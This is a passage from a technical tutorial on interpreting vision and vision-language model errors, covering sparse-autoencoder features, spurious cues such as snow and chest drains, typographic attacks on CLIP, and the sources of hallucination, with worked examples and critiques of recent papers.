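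There were three baselines, all choosing from the same phrases. One picks at random. Text-To-Concept picks the phrases most similar to the image as a whole. TEXTER first generates an image that exaggerates what mattered for the prediction, then picks phrases similar to that. These are the results for ResNet-18, using the top three phrases and adding up the changes over the six distances:

| Method | Mean directional score | Negative scores | Insertion | Deletion |
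|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.043 | 65% | 0.009 | 0.158 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.053 | 29% | −0.017 | 0.152 |
| TEXTER | 0.068 | 28% | 0.058 | 0.257 |
| FaithTrace | 0.190 | 0% | 0.250 | 0.487 |

The other four classifiers gave similar results. At most 2% of FaithTrace's scores were negative, compared with at least 18% for every baseline. But FaithTrace chooses the phrases with the highest directional scores, so no method that chooses from the same list could beat it on that metric. The influence curve is a somewhat better test because it uses larger changes and compares the class with rival classes, but those changes follow the same directions. Deletion also lowered confidence for random phrases, about as much as for Text-To-Concept, so some of the drop probably comes from simply disturbing the activation.

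The classifier labeled one image of a jay as a little blue heron. For this image, the baselines produced "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which fit almost any bird. FaithTrace produced "wetland habitat", a much more useful hypothesis about the error because most of the heron pictures in the training data show wetlands. However, the language models generate phrases for the predicted class, so many of the phrases describe a typical heron whether or not they fit the jay.

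What would raise a score also differs from what did raise it. Suppose a husky has a plain grey face and is not howling. The grey-face feature has an activation of 2, and each unit adds 0.3 to the "wolf" score. The howling feature has an activation of 0, but each unit would add 0.9. Howling has the larger slope, but it contributed nothing to the score, so removing that feature would change nothing. The grey face contributed 0.6. Yamauchi and colleagues measure the slope, which shows what the classifier is sensitive to near this image. An explanation of the error also has to account for how active each feature was.

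### Output-based explanations of CLIP

CLIP classifies an image by choosing the class name whose text representation is most similar to that of the image. Images and text share one space, so researchers can describe a neuron's effect on the output directly in words. Gandelsman and colleagues did this in 2024 by tracing how a neuron influences the output through the attention heads, the parts of later layers that move information between patches. In simplified notation,

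effect of neuron n = sum over patches p and later heads k of aₙ(p) × Aₖ(p) × P Vₖ wₙ

Here aₙ(p) is the neuron's activation on a patch, Aₖ(p) is head k's attention to the patch, and wₙ is the vector the neuron writes. The matrices Vₖ and P map that vector through the head into the space shared with text. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction captured most of that effect. The researchers approximated this direction as a sum of a few text representations, which is how they found "yacht" and "cabriolet" together.

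The researchers then used these descriptions to predict errors. To make CLIP mistake dogs for deer, for example, they took the 100 neurons that best separate the two classes and collected the words those neurons promote alongside "deer". A language model wrote scenes that combined a dog with some of these words, and an image generator drew them. The researchers removed images that contained a deer or lacked a dog. CLIP still classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 images as "deer". For four other pairs of classes, the average was between 5.3 and 8.0. It was at most 1.3 when the words came from random neurons, and at most 5.0 when they were chosen only for their similarity to the wrong class. These success rates are modest, but circular descriptions could not have predicted new errors.

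Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, moved from neurons to SAE features and combined both kinds of evidence. They label each feature from its strongest images, then estimate its contribution to the score y of a class on one particular image:

contribution = y − (y with the feature set to zero) ≈ a × ∂y/∂a

where a is the feature's activation. The logit lens, by contrast, gives a feature the same score on every image, so it can't explain why CLIP misclassified one husky and not another. When the researchers deleted features one at a time, starting with those ranked highest, the class score fell faster with their ranking than with the logit lens.

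The method first measures how much each feature usually contributes on true images of a class. It then takes images of other things that CLIP confidently assigns to that class, and flags any feature whose contribution is more than three standard deviations above its usual level. This search found over 220 failure cases. In some, CLIP had correctly recognized what was in the image but the class name was ambiguous, as with "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Others involved compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", words written in the image, or misleading cues.

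The method could easily miss the 30 huskies. Suppose the wolf feature usually contributes 0.04 on real wolves, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A husky on which it contributes 0.035 would look normal. The method would flag a feature that contributes 0.09 because someone has written "wolf" on the husky's collar. It therefore finds errors in which a feature contributes much more than usual, but not those in which the classifier treats a husky like an ordinary wolf.

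### Written words in images

In 2021, Goh and colleagues described typographic attacks, in which adding a written word to a picture can make CLIP classify it by the word instead of the object. Later work has traced this error to particular attention heads.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote wrong class names on photographs and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify either the object or the written word from the activations at each layer. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy on the word rose abruptly in the second half and was over 99% by the last layer in every model tested. CLIP's activations therefore carry information about both the object and the word, and the error arises from how much each affects the answer.

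The researchers then found heads with unusually high attention to written text and changed where that attention was directed. Directing it away from the image patches weakened the attack, and directing it back strengthened the attack, which is good evidence that the heads help cause the error. Switching such heads off improved accuracy on the altered photographs by up to 22.06% and reduced it by less than 1% on ordinary ones.

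Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked at the features inside each attention head. Some are active on images that look alike, such as Siamese cats, and others on images that share only similar written text. In their opening example, CLIP classifies a cat with the word "Goose" written over it as a goose. Reducing text-reading heads' attention to the image improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9%, across five versions of CLIP and four benchmarks, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1%. A variant that intervenes only when a head's output is unusually large reduces this loss further.

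Both ways of labelling from the wolf example fail for a feature that responds to the written word "goose". Labelling its images by the true class of the object gives a meaningless mixture of cats, cars and chairs, while labelling them by CLIP's answers gives "what the model calls a goose". The right description is "the written word 'goose'", and under that description the feature's response is correct. A dataset's class label names only one thing in the image, so a researcher should compare a feature with everything the image contains before concluding that its response is wrong.

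### Removing the feature

An intervention on the wolf feature would set its activation to zero on all 200 images. The table gives three constructed results:

| | Wolves called "wolf" | Huskies called "wolf" | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90 | 30 | 160 |
| Result A | 86 | 6 | 180 |
| Result B | 12 | 4 | 108 |
| Result C | 90 | 29 | 161 |

In result A, the feature causes most of the errors, while the real wolves have enough other wolf-like characteristics to keep their label. In result B, the feature also causes the errors, but the classifier needs it to recognise wolves at all, so removing it would be a poor fix. Result C suggests that the feature occurs alongside the errors without causing them. Huskies that were only narrowly classified as wolves might change label after almost any disturbance, so the researcher should also remove a random feature with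 a similar activation and compare the results.

Result C is weaker evidence than it looks, because other parts of the network may compensate for the missing feature. Gandelsman and colleagues found that many CLIP neurons encode the same concept, so removing one reveals little. They also replaced the effects of all the neurons in one layer with their averages. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, was 52.3% when the later layers could respond to the change, but 29.6% when the researchers averaged only the contributions that pass through later attention heads to the output. They attribute the difference to this self-repair. A researcher should therefore remove a feature together with similar ones before concluding that it has no role in an error.

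Removing the feature also doesn't help explain why the classifier calls ten of the wolves huskies, because the feature is already inactive on them. The equivalent test for these wolves is to set the feature to the value it usually has on wolves and check whether the classifier's answer changes to "wolf".

Sometimes the cause isn't visible in the misclassified image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) traces errors to regions of the training images. For a sheep that a classifier called a dog, the two most harmful training images were a Dalmatian that resembled the sheep and a picture of a dog and a sheep together, in which the dog was the region that mattered. In another experiment, a classifier called sheep cows because the test images lacked a coloured patch that had accompanied sheep in training. A map of the important regions in the test image highlighted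 only the sheep.

### A procedure for one misclassified input

1. Write down the true label and anything else in the image that could matter, including written words.
2. Record the classifier's answer and the scores of the true class and the predicted class.
3. Rank the active features by how much they contribute to the difference between those two scores.
4. Describe the leading features from their activating images, with examples from the whole range of activations and both true and predicted labels. Compare misclassified images with correctly classified ones of the same true class.
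5. Describe the same features separately by the class scores they raise or lower.
6. Remove each feature, then groups of similar features, and record the new answer. Repeat this with random features and on correctly classified images.
7. If no removal corrects the answer, add features that are usually active on the true class but are missing here.

Four constructed cases show how to read the results:

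| True label | Answer | Description from inputs | Description from outputs | Answer after intervention | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | Wolf | A plain grey face | Raises "wolf" | Husky, after removal | The classifier treats a grey face as evidence of a wolf |
| Husky | Wolf | A plain grey face | No clear effect | Wolf, after removal | The feature accompanies the error, or others make up for it |
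| Husky with "wolf" on its collar | Wolf | The written word "wolf" | Raises "wolf" | Husky, after removal | The feature read the word correctly, but the classifier used it to name the animal |
| Wolf | Husky | A plain grey face; inactive here | Raises "wolf" | Wolf, after adding the feature | The classifier missed a characteristic it relies on, or the image lacks it |

The two descriptions in the first row would not explain the error on their own, because a feature can respond to grey faces and still raise the "wolf" score too little to change the answer.

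## When the model relies on a spurious cue

A spurious cue is something in the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the answer is about. If most of the wolves in a training set stand in snow, a classifier can learn to answer "wolf" whenever there is snow. It will do well on similar test images and fail on a husky in snow or a wolf on grass.

Snow can also mislead the explainer. Suppose a feature responds to snow, and the five images that activate it most all show wolves in snow. An explainer given these images may well label the feature "wolf". The classifier's reliance on snow is a fault in the model, the label is a fault in the explanation, and either can occur without the other. Together they are hard to notice, because people expect a feature labelled "wolf" to raise the "wolf" score. It therefore makes sense to get the label right before asking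 what the model relies on.

### Steering on a blank image

One way to keep the surroundings out of a description is to show the explainer no activating examples at all. Ferrando and colleagues steer a feature in the vision part of a vision-language model while the model processes a blank white image, and then ask the model to describe what the image highlights. The vision part turns the image into one activation vector hₚ for each patch p. With dᵢ as the feature's decoder column and α as the steering strength, the intervention is

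do(hₚ := hₚ + αdᵢ) for every patch p

The language part of the model receives the altered vectors and writes one sentence. The researchers chose α using 500 features. Replacing the white image with black images or random noise gave similar results. Their hybrid method, Steering-informed Top-k, shows the model the five images that activate the feature most and adds αdᵢ to the activations for those images too.

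They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on a middle layer of two vision encoders, one from Gemma 3 and one from InternVL3-14B. In each case, the language model that came with the encoder wrote the descriptions. Four metrics then scored them:

- **Overlap:** a segmentation model marks the part of an image that fits the description, and the score is the intersection over union with the patches where the feature is active.
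- **AUROC:** the chance that an image generated from the description activates the feature more than a random photograph does.
- **Synthetic activation:** the feature's mean activation on those generated images.
- **CLIP score:** the similarity, according to CLIP, between the description and the active regions of the top images.

The two methods that use top images have separate scores for masks and heatmaps.

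| Model | Metric | Steering | Top images, masks | Top images, heatmaps | Hybrid, masks | Hybrid, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Overlap | 0.211 | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.203 |
| Gemma 3 | AUROC | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3 | Synthetic activation | 0.324 | 0.330 | 0.364 | 0.461 | 0.505 |
| Gemma 3 | CLIP score | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.189 |
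| InternVL3 | Overlap | 0.220 | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| InternVL3 | AUROC | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.833 |
| InternVL3 | Synthetic activation | 0.141 | 0.187 | 0.183 | 0.254 | 0.252 |
| InternVL3 | CLIP score | 0.191 | 0.199 | 0.187 | 0.199 | 0.191 |

Steering alone did worse than top images on most measures, and clearly worse on AUROC. The hybrid had the best AUROC and synthetic activation on both models. Ferrando and colleagues report that it was best on every metric, but with heatmaps its overlap was lower than with steering alone. At a later layer of Gemma 3, steering had the best overlap.

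All four metrics score a description against the inputs that activate the feature, so they favor methods that use such inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output-anchored descriptions were at the same disadvantage on their input test. None of the metrics measures whether the feature changes the model's decision.

### Animals in the foreground

Steering's main advantage was on features that respond to the background. For one of these, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering gave "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries", and the hybrid gave "Flowering tree branch". Birds often sit on branches, so they recurred in the activating images. Ferrando and colleagues call this kind of mistake contextual bias.

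To count such mistakes, they took the 300 features for which the overlap scores of the steering and top-image descriptions differed most. Gemma 3 27B sorted every description into "background", "animal" or "other". The researchers then counted the features that steering described as background and another method described as an animal:

| Images shown with | Gemma 3, top images | Gemma 3, hybrid | InternVL3, top images | InternVL3, hybrid |
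|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 23 | 12 | 19 | 13 |
| Heatmaps | 125 | 116 | 125 | 117 |

The paper gives the 125 cases on Gemma 3 as 47.7%, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%, the percentage it gives for the same count on InternVL3. Since 47.7% would be 143 cases, either the count or the percentage is wrong. The hybrid avoided only nine of the mistakes that top images with heatmaps led to if the count is right, or 27 if the percentage is. Either way, masking the inactive parts of the images helped far more than adding steering did.

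Steering has zero mistakes in this comparison only because the researchers used the steering description to define a mistake. The 300 features are also the ones on which the methods disagreed most, so the mistake rate among all features could be much lower.

Steering can also introduce mistakes. When the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B the blank image without steering, it described a stylized bird in flight. The 4B and 12B versions correctly described a blank space, although steering descriptions generally improved with the size of the language model. The prompt includes the claim that the image highlights some element, which may lead the model to name one. Random vectors of the same length produced descriptions with an AUROC of 0.44, compared with 0.69 for real features in the same test, so most steering descriptions do depend on the feature. But someone who gets "a bird" from a blank image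 should check the model's output without steering.

Comparing a feature's top-image description with its steering description is also an easy way to check the top-image description. The more closely the two resembled each other, the better the top-image description scored, except on Gemma's CLIP score. Another check is Causal Feature Explanation, which traces an activation back to the patches that caused it.

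### Why a cue needs both descriptions

Suppose a classifier uses snow to recognise wolves. An input-anchored explanation with the right label shows that a feature is active on snow, but a classifier can represent snow without using it to recognise wolves. An output-anchored explanation shows that the feature raises the "wolf" score, but a feature for a legitimate cue, such as muzzles, would raise it too. Both explanations are needed, as in "active on snow; raises 'wolf'", to show that the classifier relies on a spurious cue.

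A cue can be common in the training data and still have little influence on the model. Waterbirds, a standard dataset for testing this, shows waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports that three vision models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, didn't seem to pick up the correlation between bird type and background. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made that correlation perfect in their own version of the data and trained DINOv2 on it. In the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, that model classified only 51.6% of images correctly. Whether a model uses a cue thus depends on how it was trained, and can't be determined by inspecting the dataset.

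A spurious cue can be found by working back from the classifier's output. In *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a language model describes a picture, an image generator draws it, and the classifier's probability for a class guides the next description. A captioning model then describes the pictures that scored highly. On Waterbirds, frequent words in the captions included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The method works without access to the classifier's activations, so it can't identify the internal feature that carries the cue. A picture that scores highly for "waterbird" will usually contain a bird as well as water, and either could have raised the score, so the frequent words are only candidate cues to test.

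### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, with a chest drain. This tube is easy to see on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. It would then be most likely to miss patients who haven't been treated yet. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) found a sign that MedCLIP, a model for medical images, relies on drains in this way. Among X-rays without pneumothorax in one public dataset, the model's confidence in the disease was higher when there was a drain. This association doesn't establish that the drain raised the model's confidence, because patients with drains may differ in other ways.

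Fel and colleagues studied an extreme version of the problem. From CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, they took 576 images with both pneumothorax and a drain and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of RAD-DINO, a vision model for X-rays, without changing the model itself. Their test set had 100 patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses a milder version of this setup, with drains in 75% of the pneumothorax cases.

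To find the cue, they trained an SAE with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO and kept the 120 features that best separated the training images with pneumothorax from those without. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the five X-rays that activated each feature most, with the active patches highlighted, and scored the feature from 0 to 10. The researchers tried two prompts:

- The tube prompt explained that every pneumothorax case had a drain and asked how specifically the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. It led to 24 features with a score of at least 8.
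- The general prompt never mentioned drains and asked whether the feature marked a cue that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. It led to 38 such features, 18 of which the tube prompt had also selected.

A feature for the slanting path of a drain across the chest scored highly with both prompts. With the general prompt, features for ECG leads, text printed on the image and the edge of a black border also scored highly. These labels are input-anchored, so they don't show whether the classifier uses any of the features. The task also makes contextual bias likely, because every collapsed lung in the training images comes with a drain.

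For the output side, the researchers changed how the classifier could use the cue. They ranked 600 X-rays by how strongly the selected features were active. Among patients with the same diagnosis, they compared the top 40% with the bottom 40%, and the average difference in RAD-DINO's activations gave a direction v for the cue. Then they trained the readout again with a penalty for relying on v:

loss = task loss + λ × mean of (∇s(z) · v)²

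Here z is the activation vector for an image, s(z) is the pneumothorax score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear readout, s(z) = w · z + b, so the gradient ∇s(z) is w. The penalty is then zero only if w · v = 0. In that case, moving an image's activations along the drain direction v doesn't change the score, even though RAD-DINO still represents the drain.

Without the penalty, accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier often relied on the drain when it didn't match the disease. The same readout trained on balanced data reached 56.0%. A penalty based on human-supervised drain labels closed most of this gap. Claude's selections gave the best results with eight directions instead of one, and in several cases these results matched or exceeded 56.0%.

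Fel and colleagues also checked directly whether the selected features describe drains. They projected the drain direction computed from the labels onto the eight-dimensional subspace from each prompt. The projection had length 0.98 for both prompts, where 1 would mean that the subspace contains the whole direction. A random subspace of that size would give about 0.1.

The improvement is good evidence that the classifier had relied on something in these subspaces. It doesn't show which features mattered, because the researchers penalized them all together and didn't remove them one at a time. With 25 patients per group, one patient changes a group's result by four percentage points, so small differences above 56% mean little. Even the balanced classifier was barely better than guessing on its worst group. The method also depended on drain labels more than its description as autonomous suggests.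 The researchers used them to balance the 600 X-rays and to choose settings on a validation set, which someone looking for an unknown cue couldn't do.

### Cues that rarely accompany the class

Claude had to judge from pictures which features were spurious. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for a statistical sign instead: a concept that strongly influences a class but seldom occurs with it. They use cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict what the MLPs in the same and later layers write. Each feature s therefore has a decoder vector for each layer it writes to, and the strength of its connection to a later feature t is

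w(s → t) = (sum of s's decoder vectors for the layers between s and t) · eₜ

where eₜ is the encoder row of t. Two features can have a large w and hardly ever be active together, so the researchers multiply it by the probability that both are active:

ŵ(s → t) = P(s and t both active) × w(s → t)

One method for finding a class's spurious cues starts with the feature that most influences the class score, called t. It uses images of the class from three datasets to measure how often each earlier feature is active on the same image as t. It flags a feature as spurious if the feature has a strong connection to t but low co-occurrence with it. In a ViT trained on ImageNet, the method flagged "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, both of which earlier research had found by other means.

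As a validation, Chen and colleagues replaced the ten most important features for a class with their average activations and measured the classifier's accuracy on 50 random ImageNet classes:

| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by co-occurrence alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by w alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
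| Top ten by ŵ | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The combined weight ŵ identified important features much better than either of its parts. This validates the connections in general, but the only evidence for the "spurious" label is a few examples and their agreement with earlier work.

The definition also has a serious gap, because a spurious cue can meet it. Chen and colleagues call a feature "causal" if it has a strong connection and often occurs with the class. A chest drain in Fel and colleagues' training data would meet both conditions, as would snow if nearly all photographs of wolves showed it. Combining three datasets helps only if at least one of them has wolves without snow. The method suits cues like graffiti, which appears on few freight cars but strongly raises the model's score for that class.

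The researchers also tried removing a cue on Waterbirds. They traced the features that influenced a CLIP-based classifier on images with water and on images with land. They assumed that features found in both sets identify birds, and replaced those found in only one set with their average values. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. With an ordinary SAE and the same selection rule, accuracy on waterbirds over land rose only to 53%, and replacing random active features lowered it to 22%. Chen and colleagues give no results for birds over water. If the intervention mainly pushed answers towards "waterbird", accuracy would fall most on landbirds over water.

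### Testing a suspected cue

The following procedure combines the two kinds of explanation for one feature, one cue and one class:

1. Describe the cue from the feature's activating inputs. Include inputs with the cue but not the class, and inputs with the class but not the cue.
2. Test the effect by adding the feature on inputs without the cue, and record the class score.
3. Remove the cue from the input and leave the rest unchanged. As a control, remove something of equal size elsewhere.
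4. Restore the input and remove the feature from the activations. As a control, remove a random feature with a similar activation.
5. Compare the results of steps 3 and 4 on the same inputs.

If the description doesn't match when the feature is active, the explainer has probably named the surroundings instead of what the feature detects. For example, a feature labelled "snow" needs a new label if it is active on wolves over grass and inactive on empty snowfields. If the cue and the class always occur together, as in the confounded X-rays, no existing input can show which label is right, and the researcher has to find or make inputs where they occur separately.

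If adding the feature doesn't change the score, the feature may not connect the cue to this class, though another feature could. A mistake in the intervention can produce the same result. In a small test model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), the matched direction pointed the opposite way from the real feature. Steering with it pushed the output below zero, and because the model's last step set negative values to zero, the measured effect was exactly 0. Trying both signs and several strengths would reveal this kind of mistake.

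**If removing the cue from the input has no effect,** the model either doesn't use the cue or has enough other evidence for the same answer. Removal often has no effect even when the cue correlates strongly with an answer in the data, as Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found in *UNMASK*. They studied BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposed surface patterns that might give away the answer, and ten of them passed statistical tests. GPT-4o then edited each pattern out of example sentences while preserving the relation between them. This lowered the probability of the associated answer for nine of the ten patterns on BERT but only six on RoBERTa. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, even though it made the odds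 of a contradiction ten times as high in the data.

An edit can change more than the cue, so a positive result needs some caution. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat their measured effects as upper limits. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that editing an X-ray can alter another finding or move a support device. Masking parts of the image, with control masks of equal area, is cruder than editing but easier to check. Fel and colleagues used this method on a classifier they had deliberately trained to recognise chain saws by the wood in the picture. Hiding the wood lowered the "chain saw" score by about 75%, while hiding the saw barely changed it.

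**If removing the feature has no effect,** the model may still rely on the cue. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) compared steps 3 and 4 on a classifier for 70 families of aircraft. It used eight features with recognisable subjects, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and the 50 image patches that activated each one most. Blurring a patch and its neighbours changed the classifier's answer in 22.0% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same kind. Setting the feature to zero everywhere in the image never changed the answer. It lowered the correct class's score by an average of 0.098, compared with 4.5 for blurring.

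Sharma's explanation is that the classifier spreads its evidence over several features and places, so a single feature is only a small part of it. The comparison is also uneven, because blurring a region removes everything in it, including details unrelated to the feature, and the region can cover nine of the 49 positions in the classifier's final grid. The next step, as with misclassified images, is to remove groups of related features.

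Even removing a whole direction may leave the cue available in another form. In one Waterbirds experiment, Fel and colleagues erased background information from a middle layer of DINOv2, so that linear classifiers could hardly detect it there. A nonlinear classifier still detected it with an AUROC above 0.98, and linear classifiers could detect it again two layers later.

The result can also depend on the particular SAE. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting point and matched their features by direction. Depending on the model and layer, removing a feature had nearly the same effect as removing its match for 12% to 70% of the matched features. Step 4 is therefore worth repeating with a second SAE.

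**The comparison in step 5** has four possible results, assuming that the controls have little effect:

| Removing the cue from the input | Removing the feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer | Changes the answer | The model relies on the cue, and this feature carries much of its effect |
| Changes the answer | No change | Other features also carry the cue, or the edit removed something else that matters |
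| No change | Changes the answer | The feature responds to more than the cue, so its description is wrong or too narrow |
| No change | No change | The model doesn't need the cue here, though it may on inputs with less other evidence |

In the first case, the feature is a reasonable target for repair. The Spurious Correlation Removal test, which *Aligned Training* (2026) uses to compare SAEs, checks such a repair on a whole dataset. It sets the features for the cue to zero and measures accuracy on balanced data, where the cue no longer predicts the answer. For the wolf classifier, that means testing it on wolves and huskies, each with and without snow. If accuracy rises on wolves over grass but falls just as much on wolves in snow, the feature was probably also helping the classifier recognise wolves.

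## When the model reports something that is not there

Suppose a vision-language model, which takes an image and a text prompt, describes a photo of a laid table. Beside the plate is a spoon, but the model's description mentions a fork. The fork is hallucinated content, and it could have come from any of three sources:

- **False representation:** a feature for forks is active, so the model represents a fork that isn't there.
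- **Habits of language:** no fork feature is active on the image, but "fork" often follows "knife" and "plate" in text.
- **Override:** the model represents the spoon correctly, but later layers replace it with a fork.

All three are mistakes, unlike a result that a model knowingly invents for a tool it couldn't use. They also differ from an explainer's false statements about an activation.

| Source | Input-anchored explanations | Output-anchored explanations | What should remove the fork |
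|---|---|---|---|
| False representation | A feature labelled "fork" is active on the image | The same feature promotes "fork" | Setting that feature to zero |
| Habits of language | No feature labelled "fork" is active on the image | Features for words already written promote "fork" | Changing those words, or removing their features |
| Override | A feature labelled "spoon" is active on the image | Middle layers favor "spoon", later ones "fork" | Removing the later features that promote "fork" |

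One way to look for a false representation is to apply the logit lens at the image patch positions. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) uses the resulting word scores as a proxy for visual evidence. But a high score for "fork" on a patch shows that the model associates the patch with that word, so the score is closer to the model's belief than to the evidence.

It isn't clear how common each source is. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) describes a manual check of 200 hallucinations and attributes about 16% to faulty perception, 20% to reasoning that drifted from the evidence, and 10% to both, which leaves at least half unexplained.

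### A probe trained on what the model mentions

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, looked for false representations in LLaVA, an open vision-language model. They trained a probe as follows:

1. Ask LLaVA to describe every object in a set of photos.
2. For each kind of object, record whether the description mentions it. Whether the object is in the photo doesn't matter.
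3. For every token of the conversation, including the image patches, join the activations from all layers into one long vector.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the mentioned objects from any one of these vectors.

Tan and colleagues show the result for one conversation, in which LLaVA described two benches in a photo of a skateboarder. The photo has no benches. The probe gave "bench" a high probability at some of the image patches and again around the point where LLaVA wrote "benches". They conclude that the false belief may have begun when the model processed the image.

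The labels chosen in step 2 determine what the probe can show. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photos contain a bench, and LLaVA mentions a bench for 90 of those 100 and for 30 of the other 900. A probe trained on what the photos contain should give a low probability for those 30, because it is trained to detect real benches whether or not LLaVA mentions them, as far as the activations allow. A probe trained on LLaVA's mentions should give a high probability for those 30 and a low one for the ten photos where LLaVA missed the bench. This second probe tracks what LLaVA reports, which is usually a better guide to the model's belief than what the photo contains.

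The two labels agree on 960 of the 1,000 photos, so probes trained on either could score well while learning much the same thing. Only a probe's accuracy on the other 40 would show whether it follows the evidence or the model's output. Tan and colleagues give no accuracy figures, for such cases or overall. A mention is also an imperfect sign of belief, because LLaVA might represent a bench without mentioning it, or write "bench" purely from learned word patterns.

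### Whether the probe only predicts upcoming words

A sceptic could object that the probe only predicts which words LLaVA will write and doesn't show what LLaVA represents in the photo. This objection is strong for the tokens of the reply, because the probe's input there includes the vector for the current word and the last layer's activations, from which the model computes its next word. A high probability for "bench" around the word "benches" is therefore unsurprising.

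The activations on the image patches are better evidence. LLaVA processes its input from left to right and the image comes first, so they can't depend on the prompt or the reply. They could still predict the reply indirectly. If LLaVA often mentions benches when it describes skate parks, the probe could learn to respond to ramps, and a high "bench" probability would then show only that the model had recognised a ramp.

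A researcher could test this by comparing skate park images where LLaVA mentions a bench with similar ones where it doesn't. A stronger test would remove the probe's "bench" direction from the image patches and check whether LLaVA still mentions a bench. To test the reply tokens, the researcher could ask about the colour of the skateboarder's helmet and see whether the probe still detects a bench when the model has no reason to mention one.

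Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, used two controls that would also help here. They studied mirages, in which a model answers a question about an image as if it had seen the image, even when there is none. They labelled a reply "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if it said that it couldn't answer without the image. As the first control, they reworded each question several times to find matched pairs, in which the image and the meaning of the question were the same but the labels differed. As the second, they trained a simple text classifier on the words of the replies. The table compares its accuracy with that of linear probes on the residual stream:

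| Model | Examples | Probe on activations | Classifier on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | All | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | Matched pairs | 72.2% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | All | 59.0% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | Matched pairs | 61.2% | 52.2% |

Without matching, the words alone predicted the label better than the activations. With matched pairs, the probes outperformed the words by 7 and 9 points, so the activations seem to contain something that a simple word count misses. A stronger text classifier might narrow that gap. Another probe, trained on the difference between activations with and without the image, reached 91.8% and 77.4% on the matched pairs. But the labels also come from comparing replies with and without the image, so part of this accuracy may result from how the labels were made.

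### Imagined images and habits of language

*MIRAGE* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of images they never received are not noticeably different from their descriptions of ones they did receive. The output therefore can't show whether the model represented a false image or relied on language patterns.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that both occur. To see how much the wording of a question helps a model, they measure

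log p(correct answer | question) − log p(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on a set of college-level questions and 0.30 on a set of medical ones, so the wording helped. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, the average was −0.41, so the wording made the correct answer less likely, yet the model still produced mirages. The researchers hypothesize that the model represented false images in these cases. The evidence is indirect, because habits of language can lead to a confident wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

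They also found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder's activations. If false images exist in these models, they probably arise in the language model. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) shows that training the language model alone can prevent most mirages. Across ten base models, training reduced the rate of mirages on missing or unrelated images from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models also declined to answer some questions about valid images.

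### Correct information that later layers override

If later layers override a correct representation, the correct answer should lead at an earlier layer and then fall behind. *Self-Correction Inside the Model* (2026) reviews several studies that describe this pattern. *FADE* (2026) measures how much each part of a vision-language model pushes towards the correct answer. Attention pushed towards it both when the model was right (+1.2) and when it hallucinated (+0.8). The MLPs in layers 16 to 22 pushed towards it when the model was right (+8.4) but against it when the model hallucinated (−3.5). These averages come from only 40 correct and 10 hallucinated answers. The paper attributes the MLPs' push to habits of language, so "override" and "habit of language" can describe the same error at different stages.

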